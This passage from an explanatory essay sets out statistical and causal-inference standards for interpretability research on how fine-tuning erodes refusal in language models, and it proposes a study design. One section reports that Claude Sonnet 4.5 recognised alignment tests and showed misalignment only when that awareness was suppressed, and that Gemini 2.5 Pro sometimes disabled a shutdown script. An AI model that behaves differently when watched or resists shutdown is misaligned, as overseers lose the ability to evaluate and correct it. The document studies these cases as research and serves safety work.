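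The direction of the bias matters as much as its strength. In the Ku Klux Klan experiment, Imai and colleagues found that the estimated effect would disappear at ρ = −0.68, or at about −0.49 after allowing for sampling error. But the hidden cause they worried about, conservative ideology, would probably raise both the mediator and the outcome, which would make ρ positive and the true effect stronger than the estimate. With fine-tuning, the obvious hidden causes would make the effect look stronger than it is, because a larger update can both weaken the readout and raise compliance.

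A small hidden bias would overturn some results. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire-Related Changes*, a study of where Australian doctors practise after bushfires, found that its indirect effects fell to zero at a ρ of about 0.10. A hidden cause that explained 10% of the remaining variation in both migration and the supply of doctors would be enough to eliminate them.

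A tipping point far from zero isn't always reassuring, though, because a very high correlation may mean that the mediator and the outcome are nearly the same measurement. If ρ̃ were −0.87, the value of Cao and colleagues' rank correlation at the template token, a hidden cause would have to explain 87% of the remaining variation in both variables. The model's tendency to refuse could easily explain that much of both if the probe detects the coming refusal.

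Imai and colleagues' ρ covers only hidden causes that precede the treatment, such as the random seed. It leaves out confounders that the treatment causes, such as the size of the update, and this gap matters for fine-tuning. VanderWeele and Chiba address that case separately in *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects*.

### Ratios and bounds

Correlations suit linear models. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) describes the hidden cause with two ratios, which don't require a regression model.

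The outcome ratio, R_Y, compares the probability of the outcome at the most and least harmful levels of the hidden cause, among treated cases with the same mediator value. The selection ratio, R_A, measures how strongly the treatment and the hidden cause become associated once researchers compare cases with the same mediator value. This association can arise even when the treatment is random. If a model trained on mathematics has an unusually faded readout, something other than the data probably faded it, such as a large update. Among models with equally faded readouts, those trained on mathematics will therefore tend to have had larger updates. The two ratios combine into a *bounding factor*:

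B = (R_A × R_Y)/(R_A + R_Y − 1)

The true direct effect, as a risk ratio, is at least the observed one divided by B. Ding and VanderWeele apply this to the genetic variants and lung cancer, where the estimated direct effect was 1.72. For a hidden cause to explain away this effect, both ratios must exceed 1.72, and the larger must be at least 2.83, which is enough only if the two are equal. B is never larger than either ratio, so if the selection ratio is below 1.72, the hidden cause can't explain away the result, however strongly it affects cancer.

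Ding and VanderWeele give only a lower bound on the direct effect, and so only an upper bound on the indirect effect. Assessing whether hidden bias could explain away a harmful indirect effect requires a lower bound on that effect. Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024) derive one for mediators with two values in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*. They also show that the simple formula can be too pessimistic. In their numerical example, the formula implies that two ratios of 2.13 could explain away a direct effect, but the observed data rule out a direct effect of zero, whatever the hidden cause.

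The *mediational E-value* of Smith and VanderWeele turns the approach into a single number. For an indirect effect with risk ratio RR, it is

RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

The E-value is the value both ratios must reach if they are equal. If fine-tuned models comply with 60% of harmful requests and the mediation formula predicts 20% with the mediator restored, the risk ratio is 3 and the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.45.

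An E-value that is large in medicine may not be large in fine-tuning research. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older German workers, calls its E-values relatively high, including 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men. Few hidden causes in public health multiply a risk by five, but changes in training recipe can easily do so. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate more than fiftyfold just by fine-tuning it on Alpaca. The E-value also depends on how researchers describe the outcome. If they describe it as refusal in the same example, restoring the mediator raises the rate from 40% to 80%, a ratio of 2, and the E-value falls to 3.41.

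Most safety studies report differences in percentage points, for which Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, give a bound. They assume a randomised treatment and correct the predicted outcome of the hybrid with two terms, one for each treatment group. Each is at most

√(v(g − 1))

where v is the variance in average outcomes that the hidden cause produces, and g is the most that selecting on a mediator value can multiply the frequency of any level of the hidden cause. Suppose the hidden cause shifts compliance with a standard deviation of 10 points, so v = 0.01. With g = 1.36, each correction can reach 6 points, and together they could cancel the 12-point effect in the earlier example. In other words, the estimate would be in doubt if some kinds of update were just 36% more common among models with a given readout.

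### When the swap is exact

All these calculations estimate how wrong an inferred hybrid outcome might be. Cross-model patching computes that outcome directly, so ρ and the E-value don't apply. But the patch may still have changed things the explanation doesn't mention, and the result may depend on incidental choices in the experiment.

Researchers can also vary those choices, just as they can vary ρ, and report the range of results. However, some changes test a different claim rather than the same claim in another way.

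| Choice | Same claim, another test | Different claim |
|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt | A close paraphrase of the request | An unrelated harmful request |
| Ablation method | Averages from several sets of harmless prompts | Zero instead of a value the model normally takes |
| Layer | The layers just above and below | A layer much nearer the output |
| Dose | Slightly more or less than the shift in fine-tuning | Several times that shift |
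| Metric | Refusal margin and probability of a refusal | The first word only, when the claim is about harmful help |
| Judge | A second classifier, or people | A judge that rates politeness |
| Prompt set | Similar requests from another source | Jailbreaks |
| Training seed | The same recipe with a new seed | A different dataset |

If restoring a refusal direction lowers harmful compliance by 30 points in the main experiment and by 22 to 35 points across the middle column, the finding is robust. If a second judge finds a reduction of only 9 points, the first may have been counting polite openings as refusals. A different result in the last column needn't count against the claim, but it limits how far the claim extends. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six GPT-2 heads towards their values on another prompt, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion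 to the distance moved. An experiment's result therefore depends partly on the dose, which a study should always state.

Changing one experimental choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. Eight choices with three options each give 6,561 versions of an experiment. That is too many to run, but a random sample of 100 would show how often the conclusion holds.

### Circuits that change with the sample

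Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much interpretability results vary in this way. They looked for circuits behind three simple language tasks, including the GPT-2 name task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. A circuit here is a set of *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

In exact patching on GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied so much between prompts that its standard deviation was often about half its average. Exact patching of every edge takes a lot of compute, so most searches use a faster gradient-based approximation. With the basic version of that approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

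They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an index of 0.54. Across models and tasks, the index averaged 0.56 for resampled data, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling may score lowest partly because a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of the originals.

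Changing the search method had larger effects. On the task of completing a year with a later one, six of seven settings gave circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model whose answers differed from the full model's on 19% to 20% of prompts. But the most typical of these six circuits had an overlap of only 0.09 to 0.57 with the other five. Several almost unrelated circuits can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour about equally well, so a good match to behaviour doesn't identify a single mechanism.

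The study probably exaggerates the problem for the best-understood circuits. On the name task, the circuits found in this Llama model gave the wrong answer for at least 69% of prompts, so they weren't good explanations. The index also gives trivial and crucial edges the same weight. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's core could stay stable while the edges around it change. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

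Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.56 between circuits from one unchanged model, so the same index between an aligned model's circuit and its fine-tuned version's would not show that fine-tuning rewired the model. To show a change, researchers need to find overlap below a baseline, which they can get by repeating the circuit search within each model on resampled prompts.

### Baselines that should find nothing

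Finding structure in a fine-tuned model is not evidence if the method finds structure everywhere. Joshi and colleagues warn that even well-designed interpretability metrics may fail to distinguish real structure from random baselines. They cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic explanations of sparse autoencoder features scored highly even on random structure. A plausible description of a "refusal feature" or a "toxic persona" is therefore weak evidence by itself. Vetter and colleagues' persona features have better support because of the study's steering controls.

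A network with random weights is a poor baseline for studying lost safety because it can't refuse in the first place. Researchers could instead add random changes to the aligned model's weights, matching the size of the fine-tuning update in each matrix. If the harm readout weakens just as much while the model still refuses, the weakening isn't specific to lost safety. But random changes mostly miss the few weight directions that matter, so this test is easy to pass. A harder test is to compare against a model whose weights changed just as much during benign fine-tuning but that still refuses.

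Other *negative controls* keep the damaged model and change a different part of the experiment. Researchers can restore a mediator that should have no effect on refusal, such as a readout of the prompt's length, or measure an outcome that the restored mediator shouldn't affect, such as accuracy in arithmetic. They can also use these controls to estimate a rough tipping point for interventions. Suppose restoring the refusal direction lowers harmful compliance by 30 points, and restoring any one of 100 other directions by an equally large step lowers it by at most 9 points. A side effect would then have to be more than three times as strong as any in the controls to explain the whole result. This comparison is easier to interpret than a p-value, but it assumes that the control directions have the same kinds of side effects as the refusal direction.

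### Training runs are the sample

If a study tests thousands of prompts on only three fine-tuned models, the prompts are the sample for claims about those three models. For a claim about what fine-tuning does in general, the sample is the three training runs, because any peculiarity of a run can affect the results for every prompt tested on that model.

Let k be the number of runs and n the number of different prompts tested on each. The standard error of the average effect is

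√(s_r²/k + s_p²/(kn))

where s_r is the standard deviation of the true effect between runs and s_p that between prompts within a run. The following figures use invented values of s_r = 0.15 and s_p = 0.45.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs, 500 prompts each | 0.087 | ±38 points |
| 3 runs, 1,000 prompts each | 0.087 | ±37 points |
| 12 runs, 125 prompts each | 0.045 | ±10 points |

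Doubling the number of prompts barely narrows the interval, but spreading the original 1,500 prompts over 12 runs cuts it by nearly three quarters. Part of that reduction comes from a better estimate of the variation between runs, which can be estimated only very roughly from three runs. Treating all 1,500 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.012 for the first design, about seven times too small.

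Cao and colleagues got mixed results across random seeds, so variation between runs is real. Méloux and colleagues resampled prompts and changed methods but never retrained a model, so their figures don't include this variation.

The right unit of analysis also depends on how general the claim is. Cao and colleagues' 138 fine-tuned models are derived from eight chat models. For a claim about chat models in general, the effective sample size is closer to eight, and smaller still if some of those eight share training data or a developer.

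### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely test a single layer or direction. A search over 32 layers and five token positions has 160 candidates. If none has any effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about eight will look significant. In 2009, neuroscientists led by Craig Bennett illustrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Some of the thousands of locations they tested appeared to respond, but none did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field, suggests that statisticians develop similar corrections for interpretability studies that screen thousands of neurons.

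The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0003. That is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers carry much the same information. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels on the harmful and harmless prompts and repeat the entire search many times, recording the best score each time. The best score with the real labels should beat nearly all of these. Comparing it with the score of one random direction is too lenient, because the real score was selected as the best of 160.

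Searching also exaggerates real effects. Suppose restoring any of the 160 candidates would lower harmful compliance by 5 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best candidate will then appear to lower compliance by about 16 points on average. Testing that candidate on new prompts removes only the part of the exaggeration that comes from the choice of prompts. Chance effects specific to one training run remain, so researchers should choose the layer, direction and dose on some fine-tuned models and measure the effect on others trained with different seeds.

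## What should a study report before it claims a mechanism?

A study can pass all of these checks and still mislead readers if it claims more than its experiments tested. The claim "this layer encodes refusal" could rest on a probe, a patch or a steering vector, and each supports a different conclusion. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed rules for matching claims to evidence.

### Three levels of evidence

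Joshi and colleagues classify claims by three levels of evidence taken from Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher level. They use refusal as a worked example.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
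| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change in the activations would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

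According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation patching reaches only the second level. They say that to answer a counterfactual question, a researcher must also work out the unobserved conditions of the original run and hold them fixed. That requirement seems too strict for cross-model patching. If the software always picks the most likely token, the prompt and the weights determine the whole run, so there are no unobserved conditions. Running the prompt again with the other model's activation then shows what the model would have written. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching gives counterfactual answers. Their caution does apply to claims about concepts, because swapping a vector doesn't necessarily swap the model's recognition of harm.

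Joshi and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to find out how often wording goes beyond the evidence. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could imply stronger evidence than the method provided. Typically, a paper had patched some components and then called them "the circuit" for a task. The figure falls to 47.0% if such conventional phrases don't count. When seven models applied the same written rules to the same claims, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, so the uncertainty is larger than the first two numbers suggest. The raters also disregarded hedges such as "may encode" when rating the claims. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how easily readers could misunderstand these papers, and Joshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure how many of the findings are wrong.

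### Stating the assumptions

Evidence at the right level may still fit several explanations. Guo and colleagues' last-layer patch, for example, was an intervention, but it would have worked wherever the damage began. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call the general problem *validation-metric substitution*. Researchers report a good score, such as a large patching effect, but don't explain why that score favours their mechanism over others. Lin and Liu propose five requirements for papers that make causal claims:

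1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that leads from the experiment to the causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test at least one core assumption, or calculate how its failure would change the result, and state what would count against the others.
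5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

The idea of stating assumptions early comes from econometrics, where researchers do it so that critics know what to examine. By this standard, Wang and colleagues would have had to state that their GPT-2 name circuit includes every route by which the model chooses the name, that patching doesn't activate a normally silent route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues later showed that the second assumption can fail when researchers patch a single direction.

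Lin and Liu also checked how often papers meet this standard, but their evidence is weaker than their headline numbers suggest. One coder examined ten papers and found no section dedicated to identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five substituted a validation metric for an argument about identification, and three did so in part. Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. The number of papers that substituted a metric was 19 under a strict rule for settling the coders' disagreements and 26 under a permissive one.

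Lin and Liu treat the zero out of 30 as their most robust finding. However, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't have found a section in the body of a paper. The remaining evidence is the ten papers, which Lin and Liu selected deliberately rather than at random. The two coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.43 for metric substitution and only 0.26 for disclosure of assumptions. The audit shows that some prominent papers lack such a section, but not how common the problem is. The argument for disclosure holds however common it is, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

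### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much theory. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend judging research by its success on *proxy tasks* (measurable stand-ins for the real goal) and using the simplest method that works.

Nanda and colleagues give the example of a set of alignment tests that had stopped being informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on them, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full explanation of how the model recognises tests. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda and colleagues didn't need to examine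 the model's activations. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they clarified this in the prompt, the model always allowed the shutdown.

A company that wants to restore refusals after fine-tuning could take the same approach. If training on ten safety examples works, as it did for Guo and colleagues, the company can use it without knowing why it works, as long as it doesn't claim to have located the damage. Much of the disagreement disappears if authors claim only what they tested. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claim, and Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic approach as one of six research programmes, none of which is best for every purpose.

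It is harder to show that success on a proxy task will carry over to new conditions. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss strategic deception. Researchers can learn how widely a repair works by testing it on many models and attacks, even if nobody knows why it works. Joshi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a proxy supports broader conclusions only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Still, researchers can test only the conditions they think of. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a repair to the weights restored refusal in four fine-tuned models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it worked less well after ordinary changes to the training settings, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded. Understanding why the repair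 worked might have helped predict these results.

Practical benchmarks also need baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could, to some extent, predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. Part of a method's apparent success on a trained model may therefore come from something other than what the model learned. Nanda and colleagues also accept that a falsifiable prediction about a model's internals can serve as a proxy task, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

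A second objection is that formal assumptions are premature in such a young field. Lin and Liu reply that they don't require any particular causal framework, only that authors state the assumptions their interventions already rely on. This answers the objection well for patching, whose main assumptions are known. Testable assumptions about the features of sparse autoencoders are harder to state, but leaving them unstated has already caused problems. As Lin and Liu recount, earlier studies treated these features as basic units of a model's representations. In 2025, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Exploratory studies are a reasonable exception, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also allows, because they aim to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

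The third objection, that checklists become a ritual, is the most serious. Authors can simply declare that their assumptions hold, as Han and colleagues did in a study where they couldn't construct one of the comparisons they needed. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones, but reviewers need time and expertise to do that. Committing in advance to predictions that could turn out wrong is a stronger safeguard.

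### A study of the last template token

A suitable claim to test, based on Cao and colleagues' findings, is that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing the model's state at the chat template's last token. They leave open whether this change causes the loss of refusal or only accompanies it. The following design could help settle the question.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good first model to study because some fine-tuning makes it much more likely to comply with harmful requests. It complied with 0.7% of them before fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instruction data such as Alpaca, but at most 1.4% after training on school mathematics or medical questions.

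The researchers should first define two mediators. The broad one is the full residual stream at the template's last token after a chosen layer. The narrow one is the component of that state along the direction of the aligned model's harmfulness probe. The layer should be well before the output, to avoid the problem with last-layer patches. In Cao and colleagues' data, the probe's readings in models with weakened and intact refusal began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. The researchers could choose the earliest layer at which the readings clearly differ. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) recommends choosing the site by what the activations represent, never by where the intervention works best.

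A study's main outcome should be harmful compliance, judged on the whole answer, with the refusal margin at the first token as a second measure. Cao and colleagues' judges sorted answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. A study should report all four categories, because a patch that turns harmful answers into incoherent text lowers compliance without restoring refusal.

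The researchers would then fine-tune 12 copies of the model on Alpaca and 12 on school mathematics, each with a different random seed. They need this many because harmful compliance in Cao and colleagues' experiments differed across three seeds for the same model and dataset by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26. The researchers would use four copies from each group to choose the layer and settle the procedure. They would keep the other eight from each group, and a new set of prompts, for a single final analysis.

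The mediation analysis runs every harmful prompt through all four combinations of model and mediator value, first with the complete state as the mediator and then with the single component. Each swap uses the other model's value on the same prompt. The study should report both indirect effects and the interaction, in percentage points and log-odds.

### Controls that could prove the claim wrong

The models trained on mathematics provide an unusually good control. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the state at this token by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, even when refusal survived. If the claim is right, copying the state from a mathematics-trained model should leave refusals intact in the aligned model and restore them in an Alpaca-trained model.

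The narrow mediator needs a different control because random directions aren't enough, as an experiment by Eftekharizadeh shows. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's opinion. In one model, intervening on a direction that predicted which option the expert had named had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

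The refusal study should therefore shuffle the harmful and harmless labels, fit a new direction to them, and repeat this 20 times. The probability that the real direction would have a larger effect than all 20 by chance is 1/21, just under 5%. Eftekharizadeh also found that directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes, so the study should match the sizes of the edits themselves and report those sizes.

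The paper could then state its main assumptions with their tests.

| Assumption | Test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patching has no effect of its own | Overwrite each state with itself; the output should stay the same | The procedure needs fixing before any result counts |
| A state from another model has its normal effect | Insert states from mathematics-trained models into the aligned model; it should still refuse | Inserting the Alpaca-trained state may break refusal just by being unfamiliar |
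| The probe's direction reflects harmfulness | Compare it with shuffled-label directions and a direction for request length | The study can make a claim only about the complete state |
| The judge recognises harmful help | Compare it with a second judge and with people on a sample of answers | The study can make a claim only about the refusal margin |

The last test would fill a gap in Cao and colleagues' study. They used two language models to judge whether a model had complied. The two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from LoRA models, but no people labelled the answers.

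### Other routes, side effects and new models

After a patch at one token, later layers can still attend directly to the request and the other template tokens. Cao and colleagues didn't examine those other template tokens, although they cite research that found safety-relevant signals there. They should restore the aligned model's states at the last template token, the other template tokens, and the request, both separately and all together, and compare the results.

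If restoring the request's states at an early layer also brings refusal back, researchers can repeat the experiment while holding the last template token's state at its fine-tuned value. If refusal no longer returns, the effect of the request passes through that token. If refusal still returns, the effect can reach the output by another route.

To check for side effects, the study should include ordinary requests and harmless requests that look harmful. Restoring the state should bring the refusal rate on both kinds of request back to the aligned model's level, but no higher.

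The researchers should then repeat the main experiment with full fine-tuning, requests from other sources and models from other families. OLMo-2-13B is an especially useful test because training on school mathematics raised its harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. If the state at the last template token carries the loss of refusal regardless of the training data, swapping it should have the same effect in the OLMo models trained on mathematics as in Llama models trained on Alpaca.

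The sensitivity analysis should give the results for each seed and show how they change with neighbouring layers, slightly different doses and the second judge. This doesn't require enormous resources. The four combinations for both mediators and the 20 shuffled directions would take about 106,000 short answers across the eight test models, assuming 288 harmful requests as in Cao and colleagues' evaluation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many such controls require no retraining.

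### What each result would mean

Suppose the aligned model complies with 1% of harmful requests and the Alpaca-trained models comply with 45%. These invented figures illustrate four possible results of swapping the complete state.

| Aligned model with the fine-tuned state | Fine-tuned model with the aligned state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | The change in this state carries most of the effect and is enough to break refusal |
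| 3% | 5% | The change is needed, but breaks refusal only together with other changes |
| 40% | 42% | The change is enough to break refusal, but other changes break it too |
| 3% | 42% | The change carries little of the effect |

The results for the narrow mediator would show whether the harmfulness reading is responsible. If swapping the complete state gives the first result but swapping the single component gives the fourth, the token has its effect through something the probe doesn't measure, though the probe could still be useful for monitoring. If swapping the component works but swapping the complete state doesn't, the patch may have activated a pathway that neither model normally uses. If the real direction does no better than the shuffled ones, the study hasn't established that harmfulness information matters.

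Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed control shows only that a causal role is "not established", since the model may use the information in some other form. This holds for the single component, but a precise null result from patching the complete state is stronger evidence against a causal role. The patch replaced everything at that position and layer, so the state there can't carry much of the effect in the tested models. The effect could still pass through another position, or enter this one at a later layer.

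If the results differ between seeds, fine-tuning probably weakens refusal in more than one way, and the paper should report how often each pattern appears, not just an average. Even the first result in the table wouldn't explain why instruction data changes this state so much more harmfully than mathematics data usually does. To investigate that, researchers would have to swap weights between the models and find out which layers introduced the change.

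### Matching the wording to the evidence

Common verbs are too ambiguous to indicate how strong the evidence is. Joshi and colleagues' guide for raters classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors classifies it as an association. The rating guide also places "mediates" at the level of intervention, so a study could use the word after any successful ablation. An ablation isn't enough to support a claim about fine-tuning, because mediation depends on the values the mediator actually takes in the models before and after fine-tuning.

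| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The probe's reading is associated with refusal" | The reading and refusal vary together across many prompts or several training runs |
| "The state encodes harmfulness" | A probe beats suitable controls on requests from new sources, and changing what it reads changes the model's judgement of harm; with the probe alone, write "harmfulness is decodable from the state" |
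| "The direction can control refusal" | Moving activations along it changes refusal more than matched control directions do, at a stated dose and without making answers incoherent |
| "The state mediates the loss of refusal" | Fine-tuning changes the state, and swapping each prompt's state between the two models changes harmful compliance more than matched controls do, with both directions of the swap reported for several seeds |
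| "The state is the mechanism" | All the evidence for mediation, an account of what changes the state and how later layers use it, tests showing that other routes carry little of the effect, and the same result with new prompts, training data and models |
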